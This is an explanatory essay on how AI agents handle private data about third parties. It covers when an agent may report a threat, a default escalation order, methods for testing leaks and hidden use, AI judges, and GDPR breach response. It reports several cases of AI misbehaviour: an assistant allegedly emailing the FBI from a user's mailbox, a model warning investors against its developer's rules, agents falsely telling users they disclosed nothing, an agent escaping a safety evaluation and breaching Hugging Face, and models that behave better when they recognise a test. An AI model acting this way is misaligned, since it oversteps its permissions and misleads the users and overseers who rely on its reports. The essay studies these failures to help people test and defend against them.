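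In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied what agents did when nobody gave them a clear job. They gave ten models invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plan and a city's budget proposals, containing problems that needed attention. The 2,400 runs used four different prompts. In runs with open prompts such as "Do what you want", agents read the records 96.9% of the time, but only 18.7% of runs produced a document or a self-chosen task. With an explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced something, but agents read the records first in only half of the runs.

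Attempts to test limits made up 0.7% of all steps, and most were reasoning about blocked software. Omitted work was far more common. A more specific prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", changed little for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested only with that prompt, worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

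The study doesn't show that agents rarely report people, because most of the models were small or old, the files never changed, and the agents had nobody to write to. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent said that it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one. The results do suggest that an assistant might see the stray payslip and do nothing, which would leave payroll unaware of its mistake.

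In screenshots shared in September 2026 and attributed to a Reddit user, ChatGPT appeared to admit that it had searched its user's connected Gmail account and reported the user to the FBI by email without permission. An X post repeating the claim drew more than 8.2 million views, but International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that anyone had sent the message. The chatbot's apparent admission is weak evidence because language models can give false accounts of what they have done. The account's sent mail or the log of tool calls would be much better evidence.

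### The developers' published rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, says Claude should treat instructions in an email that a user shares as information, not as orders. It also says Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. Reporting severe misconduct without permission could in principle be right once other options have run out, it says, but Claude should rule this out for now because Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for such reports.

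When Claude sees reason to depart from its instructions, the constitution tells it to prefer "the most cautious action available", such as raising concerns or declining to continue. Lynch and colleagues still find the constitution ambiguous in their case of the misleading safety result. The constitution also tells Claude to act as a conscientious objector to illegitimate uses of power, and one of its examples is concealing a product's risks from the public.

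OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to safeguarding people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". That wording fits users better than people like Marek, who don't interact with the agent. The *Model Spec* is firmer about actions nobody requested. As Lynch and colleagues quoted it in summer 2026, a model must not pursue additional goals of its own, including acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and should refuse to help with illicit behaviour.

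OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be judging morality for a very large number of people. The same concern applies to any developer whose agents read private mail.

These documents describe the developers' aims. GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's rule when it warned the investors, so an operator still needs technical limits on whom an agent can contact.

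### When a life is at risk

Suppose Ana's assistant knows about Marek's epilepsy and sees that the rota has him driving a forklift on the 21st. The assistant should remind Ana before then. She already knows the diagnosis, so the reminder reveals nothing new, and she can ask Marek whether his doctor has cleared him to drive.

The difficult case is when the principal can't help. While Ana is on a long flight, a former employee emails her that he will come to the factory that evening and kill his old supervisor. The supervisor has never dealt with Ana's assistant and may have no other warning.

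Human professionals may break confidentiality to prevent serious harm. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6 allows lawyers to reveal a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The GDPR also permits processing that is necessary to protect someone's vital interests. It would be strange to give an email to an AI assistant more protection than a confession to a lawyer. The harm from staying silent can also be as irreversible as the harm from a mistaken report.

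AI companies already make reports of this kind. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who told ChatGPT his detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system detected the threat, the FBI received a report, and police arrested him. Leduc (2026), in *Un internaute condamné après avoir été dénoncé au FBI par ChatGPT*, writes that a user whom OpenAI had reported pleaded guilty on 13 August to making death threats. But these users typed the threats themselves, and OpenAI reported them through its own procedures. An agent that wrote to the police from Ana's mailbox would instead be acting in her name, on the basis of a stranger's email.

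The best argument for restraint in reporting threats is the number of false alarms. Suppose agents read 100 million messages a day, and ten contain a real threat to someone's life. A detector that caught nine, and wrongly flagged only one harmless message in 10,000, would produce nine correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. The false reports would include jokes, film scripts and old threats the police already know about. Anyone could also forge an email to send armed officers to an enemy's house. And if people knew software might report them, some would stop writing honestly about their suicidal thoughts, which could also lead to deaths.

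Both sides have a point, and the agent can accommodate them by raising the alarm and letting a person decide what to do about it. If a message contains a specific and imminent threat to life, and the principal is unreachable or is the source of the danger, the agent should immediately alert someone the operator has chosen in advance. At Ana's company this could be a security officer, who can check whether the former employee exists and call the supervisor and the police. The alert should contain only the threat and the details needed to act on it.

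Private users have no security officer, so their provider would have to supply the person on call. OpenAI already handles emergency requests from authorities. Its *Government requests for user data* records ten in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one. This shows that a company can receive an urgent request without complying automatically, though not whether OpenAI should have disclosed data in the other nine cases.

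This arrangement will sometimes be too slow, and someone may die because the agent did not call the police directly. Direct calls would be easier to justify if developers tested their agents on realistic mail, including forged threats, and showed that the agents' alarms were usually correct.

The agent also doesn't always need to report grave harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a woman who says her former boyfriend used the chatbot to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the chatbot could have spared her much of this by refusing to write the reports, without contacting anyone.

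### A default order

For information that was clearly meant for somebody else, an agent can follow the same four steps unless its operator has given it a more specific rule:

1. **Stop.** The assistant stops reading the payslip and pauses any step that depends on it. It doesn't search for more, even to find out whether the strange deduction is lawful.
2. **Tell the principal.** It tells Ana that her search returned what looks like another employee's payslip, without repeating the salary, and suggests that she inform payroll. If payroll agrees that the email was a mistake, the employer can check whether it has legal duties after a data breach.
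3. **Do not use.** The assistant finishes the original task without the payslip, from a clean context if possible. Ana can't authorise it to use the figure in her pay negotiation, because the information is not hers to release.
4. **Escalate to a human.** If Ana doesn't answer and a delay could hurt someone, or if she is the one who seems to be doing wrong, the assistant refuses to help further and alerts the contact its operator has named. It doesn't choose an outside recipient itself.

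The supplier's price needs less strict handling, since the supplier meant Ana to have it. The assistant can keep comparing quotations, and has to stop and ask Ana only when a step would reveal the price or use it in a way the promise may not allow.

For a private assistant with no named contact, the last step may be just to refuse and explain why. A work assistant can do more, but the employer should tell staff in advance what the assistant will escalate and to whom. Otherwise Ana's assistant may report her to her employer without her knowing, and the people who write to her are even less likely to find out.

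The steps should not apply to every detail about another person. Because Marek wrote to Ana to help her plan around his absence, her assistant can use the dates he gave to reschedule a meeting without asking. But it should stop before using his diagnosis to decide which work he gets.

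## Testing whether an agent keeps to its purpose

Writing these rules into an agent's instructions doesn't ensure that the agent follows them. To check, a reviewer needs a test with data they know completely and a record of everything the agent did with that data. The agent's replies aren't enough, because an assistant that opened the stray payslip can write the same email as one that never found it.

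### A procedure for a reviewer

Suppose Ana's employer wants to test her assistant on one job, answering suppliers' questions about open orders. A reviewer could take these steps:

1. Write down the purpose as permitted and forbidden uses, and decide what counts as a pass before anyone has seen a result.
2. Build synthetic data: an invented mailbox, calendar and staff rota. Testing on real mail would expose third parties to the reviewer, and nobody knows everything a real mailbox contains.
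3. Plant a unique marker in each document that the task does not need.
4. Make sure a permitted path exists. Take out the forbidden documents and try the task. If it has become impossible, the task is faulty.
5. Record every step, including searches, tool results, messages to other agents, memory entries and the final output. Because the people are invented, the reviewer can log the full text.
6. Score each run for whether it completed the task and whether it broke a limit.
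7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

For the question of who can sign for the pumps, the first step might produce this:

| Act | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The order, the rota that names Jonas as the contact | Marek's message, payslips, competitors' quotations |
| Passing on | Jonas's name, to the manufacturer | The reason for Marek's absence, other suppliers' prices |
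| Keeping | Jonas as the contact until the 20th | Anything about Marek's health |
| Acting | Drafting a reply, asking Ana | Changing anyone's duties because of their health |

The rota gives the assistant a permitted way to find Jonas without opening Marek's message. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly checked that the facts an agent may share are enough to finish each of the 936 tasks in their benchmark.

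A good marker is an ordinary detail that appears nowhere else, such as an invented neurologist's name in Marek's message or a price of €4,817 in the competitor's quotation. If the name appears in a tool result, the assistant retrieved the message. If it appears in memory or in an outgoing email, the assistant kept it or passed it on. A nonsense code is a worse choice because a model can read a planted string and choose not to repeat it, as *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) warns.

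The markers should also include details that don't look like secrets. The 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time on average, but credit card details only 17.1% of the time. A reviewer who planted only card numbers would think that most of these agents rarely leak private information.

The AEPD recommends repeatable tests of this kind, which it calls "golden testing". An organisation prepares data and procedures, then compares the system's current result with a reference result it considers correct. An agent rarely words a reply the same way twice, so the reference result should be a list of required facts, forbidden facts, permitted sources and permitted recipients.

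The Spanish authority wants organisations to use golden tests to spot deviations when a system's functions or a service's legal terms change. It also expects them to automate their checks at least as much as the work they are checking, to control when updates go live, and to be able to roll them back. Ana's employer could therefore run each new version on the synthetic mailbox first and connect it to her real one only if it passes.

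The agent should also be retested when the software around its model changes. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% in OpenClaw. When a tool gains a function, the test itself has to change. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates new tasks from a tool's documentation and rewords them without changing their meaning. In one example, a user asked the agent to give a guest weekly access through a smart lock. The lock didn't offer this, so the agent gave the guest permanent access. The tests don't cover privacy leaks, but a reviewer could use the method when, say, a mail tool adds a button to forward a whole thread.

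### What the final answer leaves out

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only the final output. Its 62 scenarios concern a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can access her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant needs the manager's contact details, but its searches also return fertility appointments and emails about IVF.

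For each scenario, the researchers specified which data was appropriate at four stages: Emma's instruction, the agent's query to a tool, the tool's response and the output. Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic leaked private information in the output in 24% to 40% of scenarios. Information flowed inappropriately at an earlier stage in 82% to 94% of scenarios.

Most violations arose because Emma's instructions included more than necessary or because tools such as her calendar returned too much. An agent can't refuse text that a tool has already sent it, so the higher figures don't mean that the models themselves were at fault nine times out of ten. But an operator who knows at which stage a violation arose knows what to repair. If the mail server returns Marek's whole message in response to a sensible query, the operator needs to filter the response before it reaches the model, and changing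 the model wouldn't help.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, looked at agents that delegate work to each other. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs:

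| Arrangement | Place | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Final output | 43.2% |
| Two agents | Final output | 27.2% |
| Two agents | Messages between them | 68.8% |
| Two agents | Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents | Any of these three places | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but an internal message or the memory contained a leak. A reviewer who checked only the output would miss these leaks and conclude that dividing the work had made the system safer. El Yagoubi and colleagues call the 41.7% the share of violations that an output-only audit misses, but it is a share of all runs. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, such an audit would have missed about 61% of the runs with leaks (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

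El Yagoubi and colleagues count a message between two agents in the same system as a leak if it contains a field the task didn't need. This follows from data minimisation but is stricter than most people's idea of a disclosure. Half of their scenarios included an attack, which hardly affected how often internal messages leaked. Without an attack, they leaked in 69.3% of runs.

A memory failure may appear only several sessions after the agent saved the information. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests for this with 120 scripted episodes of up to 25 turns, 24 for each of five failures: relying on an outdated fact, choosing wrongly between conflicting facts, revealing information from another user or setting, reusing a memory after the user has revoked it, and forgetting a restriction. Fixed rules check the agent's tool calls and memory as well as its answers. A reviewer of the furniture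 shop's chatbot could write a similar episode in which a customer asks it to forget her mother's disability, then returns weeks later about a delivery.

Jiang and colleagues tested five small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average task success of 77.5%, but it passed only one of the 24 episodes on leakage. An average across all the episodes would have hidden its worst weakness. The model did not necessarily leak in the other 23, because the default scoring counts a refusal as a failure even when refusing is the safe response. Twenty-four episodes are also too few for fine comparisons. Even the difference between its one pass and the best model's ten was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

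### A paired test for hidden use

An agent can let a private fact influence a decision without copying it anywhere, in which case no marker will reveal it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with agents that browse the web. In one task, the agent read a list showing that its user held a post in a trade union, then registered the user for an event on another website, which offered registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any. Although the user had forbidden it to reveal personal details, the agent registered through the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions.

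Across 20 scenarios, agents gave the secret away through such choices in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of those sessions, the agent told the user in its final response that it had disclosed nothing, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it leaked. Shahriar and colleagues varied the secret between sessions, and ran other sessions without a secret, to rule out the possibility that an agent just preferred one option.

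A reviewer can check Ana's assistant for hidden use of private information by changing an irrelevant private detail and seeing whether the assistant's decision changes. This is the experimental counterpart of purpose noninterference, a formal property that requires that such details not affect what an agent saves.

Suppose the assistant must propose colleagues for a factory visit, and Ana has told it to choose by experience with pumps. The reviewer writes 100 mailboxes with different projects and staff, each in two versions. In one version, Marek is away because of epilepsy, and in the other he is away on the same dates for his sister's wedding. The visit is a month later.

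The reviewer runs the assistant once on each version of every mailbox and notes whether it proposes Marek, which gives 100 changed pairs. A language model's output also varies by chance, so the reviewer needs 100 unchanged pairs, in which the assistant runs twice on an identical mailbox, half with the epilepsy version and half with the wedding version. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) calls the disagreement between identical runs the "floor". Only a difference above the floor is evidence that the change had an effect.

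Suppose the decision about Marek differs in 31 of the changed pairs and 12 of the unchanged pairs, an excess of 19 points. If the two sets of pairs are independent, the standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.057

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 pairs of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would include zero.

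The result is good evidence that the reason for Marek's absence influenced some of the proposals. It does not identify which ones, or show that exactly 19 in 100 were affected. To see what the excess measures, let *p* be the probability that the assistant proposes Marek in one version of a mailbox, and *q* the probability in the other. A changed pair differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). An unchanged pair differs, on average over the two versions, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

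(*p* − *q*)²

The expected excess is therefore the average squared shift in probability, estimated here at 0.19. Since no shift can exceed 1, the average size of the shift is at least that large. It is at most 0.31, the rate at which changed pairs differ. So, leaving sampling error aside, the reason for Marek's absence shifted his chances by 19 to 31 percentage points on average. If the average was 19 points, the reason completely reversed the decision in 19% of mailboxes and had no effect in the others.

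This comparison is poor at detecting small influences because it squares the shift. If the change raised Marek's chances from 50% to 60% in every mailbox, the expected excess would be one percentage point. Bounite and Iklassov use the same two probabilities to show that there is no excess if the identical runs all come from the 50% version. A reviewer who finds no excess therefore can't conclude that the agent ignored the detail.

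Counting how often the assistant proposes Marek in each version is more informative and would show the full ten points. The counts also show the direction of the difference. If, among the 31 differing pairs, the assistant left him out only in the epilepsy version in 25 and only in the wedding version in six, then his illness led the assistant to propose him 19 fewer times in 100.

The conclusion depends on the two mailboxes differing in nothing else. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) describes an automatic check that paired cases offer the same options, in the same order and at the same cost, while the secret differs. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) shows why such care is necessary. It compared 244 pairs of runs that were meant to differ only in a secret. At one point in the runs, a program using only patterns of behaviour identified the right version 56.6% of the time, which was statistically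 distinguishable from chance. The paper traces this result to how the pairs had been constructed, and concludes that a definitive test would need a random order of generation or repeated runs.

Even a setting unrelated to the agent can change a test's outcome. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 400 security tests, changing only a random seed in the software that ran the tests. The new seed reordered the model's tools, and 59 verdicts changed. A reviewer should keep such settings the same within each pair of runs, or vary them equally in changed and unchanged pairs.

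Paired tests can also measure what an outsider could infer. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave a shopping agent a user with private troubles and created a second version of the user with different ones. Another model saw only what the shop would see and guessed which version was real. It was right about 78% of the time. In conversations where a judge had found no disclosure, it was still right about 62% to 65% of the time, depending on the agent's instructions. For example, after the user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop's assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

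### Scoring completion and limits together

An agent that does nothing will break no limits, so a reviewer has to score privacy and usefulness in the same run. Suppose 200 runs produce these results:

| | Broke a limit | Broke no limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Did not complete it | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Only 20 of the 200 runs completed the task without breaking a limit, a clean success rate of 10%. Every violation came from a run that completed the task, so this rate can't be found by multiplying the 50% completion rate by the 60% of runs that broke no limit. That would give 30%, which would be right only if completing the task and breaking a limit were unrelated. Cao and colleagues count clean successes directly in their Authorization Drift Benchmark for this reason.

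In the table, the agent stayed within its limits in 60% of runs but achieved nothing in five-sixths of those runs, which a single rate would conceal. Bounite and Iklassov found a similar effect when they tested an instruction meant to defend agents against attacks. The agent that the instruction seemed to help most made no tool call at all in 69% of the attacks it stopped.

Reviewers should record runs that crash as inconclusive, report how many there were, and run them again. In another of Bounite and Iklassov's tests, the server rejected every request, and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. Counting such runs as private would give a broken agent a better score.

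Some violations are also much worse than others, so a reviewer should report each kind separately. The reviewer may decide in advance that an agent fails if it commits a single serious violation, such as sending the diagnosis outside the company, regardless of its average score.

### How many runs are enough

If the assistant completes 300 independent runs without a leak, its true leak rate could still be about 1%. An agent that leaks with probability *r* in each run completes 300 clean runs with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 0.01, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean runs approximates this limit, so the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 0.1%.

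Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often people use the agent. If the furniture shop's chatbot handles 500 conversations a day, a 1% rate means about five leaks a day.

Small rates also add up, as they did in CIMemories. If the assistant leaks in 2% of runs, the chance of at least one leak in 50 runs is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

A short test can miss leaks. By the same calculation, a reviewer who tried this assistant 50 times would have a 36% chance of seeing none.

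These formulas require independent runs, and repeated runs of the same few tasks aren't independent. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run. If every run of every task had carried that same risk independently, the agent would have leaked at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks. It did so on 46.0%, because it leaks repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others.

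Running 300 different tasks therefore gives a better estimate of the overall leak rate than running ten tasks 30 times each. Repeated runs still help find intermittent failures. Across the 12 agents, the share of tasks with a leak was about 4 to 19 percentage points higher after five runs than after one.

### Errors by AI judges

Software can find a planted marker by searching for it, but the search may miss a paraphrase. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 labelled excerpts from agents' records. Searching for markers never raised a false alarm but caught only 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for items such as Social Security numbers raised this to 18%. An AI judge alone caught 92.6%, including cases where an agent had replaced a diagnosis code with a description of the illness.

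An AI judge's errors become more serious as agents improve and leak less often. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that their judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean excerpts. If the same judge read 1,000 messages, 20 of which contained a leak, it would catch about 19 leaks and wrongly flag about 47 of the other 980 messages. The measured leak rate would be 6.6% when the true rate is 2%, and most of the flags would be wrong.

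If the judge's error rates are known, the reviewer can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.066 − 0.048) / (0.926 − 0.048), or about 2%. But a small change in the judge's false alarm rate changes this estimate a lot. If that rate were 5.5% on this company's mail instead of 4.8%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. When leaks are rare, it is safer for a person to read every flagged message and a random sample of the rest.

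An AI judge can also change its decision when only the order of the evidence changes. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven AI judges whether to allow 98 proposed actions, then asked again with the same evidence in a different order. Six judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed 7%. Showing each judge the evidence in three orders and requiring all three decisions to agree reduced contradictory decisions from between 3% and 47% to at most 2%. However, this left 5% to 65% of the actions undecided, and someone else would have to settle them.

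It helps to make the judge give evidence for its verdicts. Guo and colleagues' judge had to identify the leaked value, where it went and the step at which it leaked. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 92.0% of a sample of 50 tasks. These details also make a wrong verdict easier for a person to spot.

Fixed scoring rules are more consistent than a judge, but they can contain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that 20 of their episodes required answers in a format that none of the models fully used. Correcting 19 of these episodes changed the scores of 39 of the 600 runs. A reviewer should therefore read some of the failed runs before blaming the agent.

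### Disputed norms

Even a perfect judge needs to be told which details the agent should withhold, and people can disagree about that. Guo and colleagues used the same three simulated attitudes to privacy as CIMemories, and kept only the details that should be withheld under all three. They then checked each case against a privacy law or policy.

Human reviewers still disagreed with this process on 5.7% of the details it had marked as private. One reviewer thought a hotel's staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences, since that would improve the service. Three personas generated by one model also can't replace three people, because they may share the model's assumptions.

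Dropping every disputed detail makes a test fairer, but it also leaves out the cases where an agent most needs judgement. A reviewer could add a third list, headed "ask first", to the lists of permitted and forbidden uses. If Ana's colleagues can't agree on whether a supplier may know when Marek will be back, the correct behaviour in the test is to ask Ana. The reviewer should also count how often the assistant asks about things it could have settled itself.

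### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail scenario. The same could happen in a privacy test if the mailbox looks artificial, for example with 30 tidy messages and one conspicuous medical secret.

A reviewer can make the agent less likely to recognise the test by surrounding the planted documents with thousands of dull messages, complete with typing errors, old threads and irrelevant attachments. They can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks artificial, and report those runs separately. Neither measure is reliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, which shows at least that the agent is capable of the failure.

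### From the test to a real mailbox

Like the earlier benchmarks, AgentCIScope is a stress test. Guo and colleagues reworded their tasks to make leaks more likely, for instance by asking for a summary in the source's own words, and kept only those in which a trial agent had leaked. So the rates of 32.5% to 94.4% on the first run describe how agents handle difficult cases. Because the trial agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, the tasks may also be harder for similar models than for others.

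A company's own test can err in the other direction, because Ana's real mailbox will contain languages, file types and office quarrels that the reviewer never thought of. The 1% limit from 300 clean runs holds only for tasks like those 300, so the reviewer should base the tasks on the kinds of request that staff actually make and publish the list with the result. If half of the real requests concern meetings and the test contains none, the result is weak evidence about half of the agent's work.

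The AEPD suggests introducing agents gradually, starting with lower-risk work and a limited number of cases. Ana's employer could begin by letting the assistant draft replies but requiring Ana to send them. Someone could check a sample of the drafts against the list of permitted uses. That person would also be reading third parties' mail, so they should see only as much of it as the check requires.

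Ana's employer could, with her knowledge, place a marker in her real mailbox, such as a payslip for an invented employee, and set an alarm for any tool call that opens it. No task would require the payslip, so opening it would show that the assistant reads too much. Nobody would need to read Ana's other messages to run the test, and the assistant would have little reason to suspect one during an ordinary working day.

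## Responding when an agent has read, kept or leaked the wrong data

An alarm on an invented payslip harms nobody. If the assistant opens a real one and saves what it says, Ana's employer has to contain the damage, and may have only three days to tell a regulator. It can take these steps in order:

1. Stop the agent's access. Revoking its credentials is safer than telling it to stop. The employer should also pause scheduled jobs, helper agents and any process that condenses old conversations into summaries, since these could make new copies.
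2. Preserve the evidence without spreading the data. Save the logs, settings and message identifiers where only the investigators can open them, and suspend automatic deletion of logs. Nobody should paste the payslip into a support ticket or ask another chatbot to analyse it.
3. Trace every copy, from the original message through notes and summaries to other agents, outside companies and backups.
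4. Decide whether the incident is a personal data breach under the GDPR.
5. Notify the regulator and the people affected where the law requires it.
6. Delete the copies, and record the deletion without repeating the data.
7. Retest the agent before restoring its access.

Tracing can take weeks, so the employer can't wait for the end of it before turning to the legal question.

### The legal test

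Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Because this definition requires a breach of security, an agent that reads more personal data than its task needs may infringe data minimisation without causing a personal data breach.

According to *Caution* (2024), from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an employee who enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules causes a data breach. If the employer's policy allows it, there is no breach, but entering the data is often still unlawful. By the same reasoning, an assistant that opens a payslip using access the employer gave it may not have caused a breach. That argument is weaker if the employer had put payslips off limits, and it fails if the assistant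 sends the payslip to a supplier.

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can supply details in stages, but must give reasons if it notifies the regulator after 72 hours. A processor, such as the assistant's provider, must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must document every breach, including those it does not report.

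Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected. The controller must inform them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. The controller doesn't have to contact them individually if encryption made the data unreadable, if later measures removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, a public announcement can replace individual messages.

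The organisation that made the mistake is the first to judge the risk. The municipality of Eindhoven did not tell residents about an earlier breach, which did not involve AI, because it considered identity theft unlikely, according to Bitdefender's *Almost all citizens of city of Eindhoven have their personal data exposed*.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments, now under negotiation, that would extend the notification deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches.

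### Reported incidents

On 14 September 2026 the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files, logged in successfully, and then searched the application for flaws by itself. The flaw it found let it open invoices and change personal data. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, describes the agent as acting on its own, but the AEPD writes that an outsider used it as an instrument, so the case differs from one in which an office assistant exceeds its task.

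The account comes from the organisation's own notification, which the AEPD had not yet analysed. The regulator named neither the organisation nor the model (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*). It is unclear how many people the breach affected. A single notification is also little evidence of how often such breaches happen, given that the AEPD (2026) counted 518 breach notifications of all kinds in June alone. The regulator still wants organisations to review their response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow.

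In two incidents from July, the breach was closer to being the agent's own act. Markovic reports that an agent broke out of an internal safety evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Neither incident involved an assistant handling its principal's mail.

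By August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had received several reports of employees entering personal data into chatbots. In one of the two cases it described, an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data against the practice's rules. In the other, an employee of a telecommunications company entered a file containing customers' addresses. The regulator did not say how many people were affected or what happened to the data, but it warned that most chatbot companies store everything users enter.

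The municipality of Eindhoven notified the same regulator on 23 October 2025. According to *Privacy and LLMs* (Lintermans), an analysis had shown that many files with personal data about residents and employees had gone to public AI websites. The municipality blocked such sites, tightened its monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, and describes their scope and impact as unclear. The municipality was already under closer supervision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024) lists data breaches among five points the regulator had been watching there since March 2023.

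An agent's operator has to rely on the logs to find out which data the agent mishandled and why, whereas an employee who uploaded a file can usually explain this. Clear rules and an approved tool may stop an employee from uploading another file, but an agent that opened the wrong message needs narrower permissions.

### Copies that survive deletion

Retention limits reduce the number of copies an operator has to find, but a deletion fails if even one summary still contains the data. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench*. They put a secret code in an agent's memory, let the system build a summary containing it, and then deleted the original record. When asked directly for the code, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revealed it in about two thirds of these cases, and in none of the control cases, where the memory had never received the code.

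That result is unsurprising, because the summary repeated the original text word for word. In a further test, the code's three parts were in separate records, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models still reconstructed the code exactly in 62% to 99% of cases.

The effective remedy was to delete every summary that drew on the original and rebuild it from the remaining records. Saleh and colleagues then recovered no codes in the settings where they had been recoverable before. But their system had a complete record of which summary came from which source, and many real systems do not. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the code again did not remove copies already in memory.

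Many memory systems also convert each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can find notes on similar subjects. The embedding is stored separately from the text, so deleting only the text may leave the embedding behind, and it can still reveal something about what the note contained.

If the assistant has passed the detail to a travel company's booking agent, Ana's employer can't delete it there. When someone exercises the right to erasure, Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires the controller to tell each recipient, but the employer still depends on the travel company to find its copies. Eindhoven was in a similar position when it asked OpenAI to delete the city's files.

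Removal is hardest once a company has trained a model on the data. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested twenty published methods of making a model "unlearn" a fact by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. None demonstrably removed the secret it was meant to erase. Another method, which corrupted the model's input instead, achieved selective forgetting in the tests but left the weights unchanged.

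Yu and colleagues also placed secrets in the agent's prompt or in the data it searched. The agents revealed the secret on 22% to 86% of queries, but standard unlearning tests detected no leak because they examine only the model's weights. In one case, a filter removed a person's date of birth from the answer, but the tool result still contained it. Such a filter may stop Ana from seeing the payslip figure, but the employer would still be storing it.

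Systems can make deletion easier by recording where each memory came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes LinEra, which uses encryption so that deleting a source also makes every memory recorded as derived from it unreadable. This can destroy a lot of useful information. When the model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When each note drew on only four messages, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. The lower scores were measured before any lost notes were rebuilt. The difference between the two cases is a good reason to keep notes short and base each one on few sources.

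### Secrets that no record states

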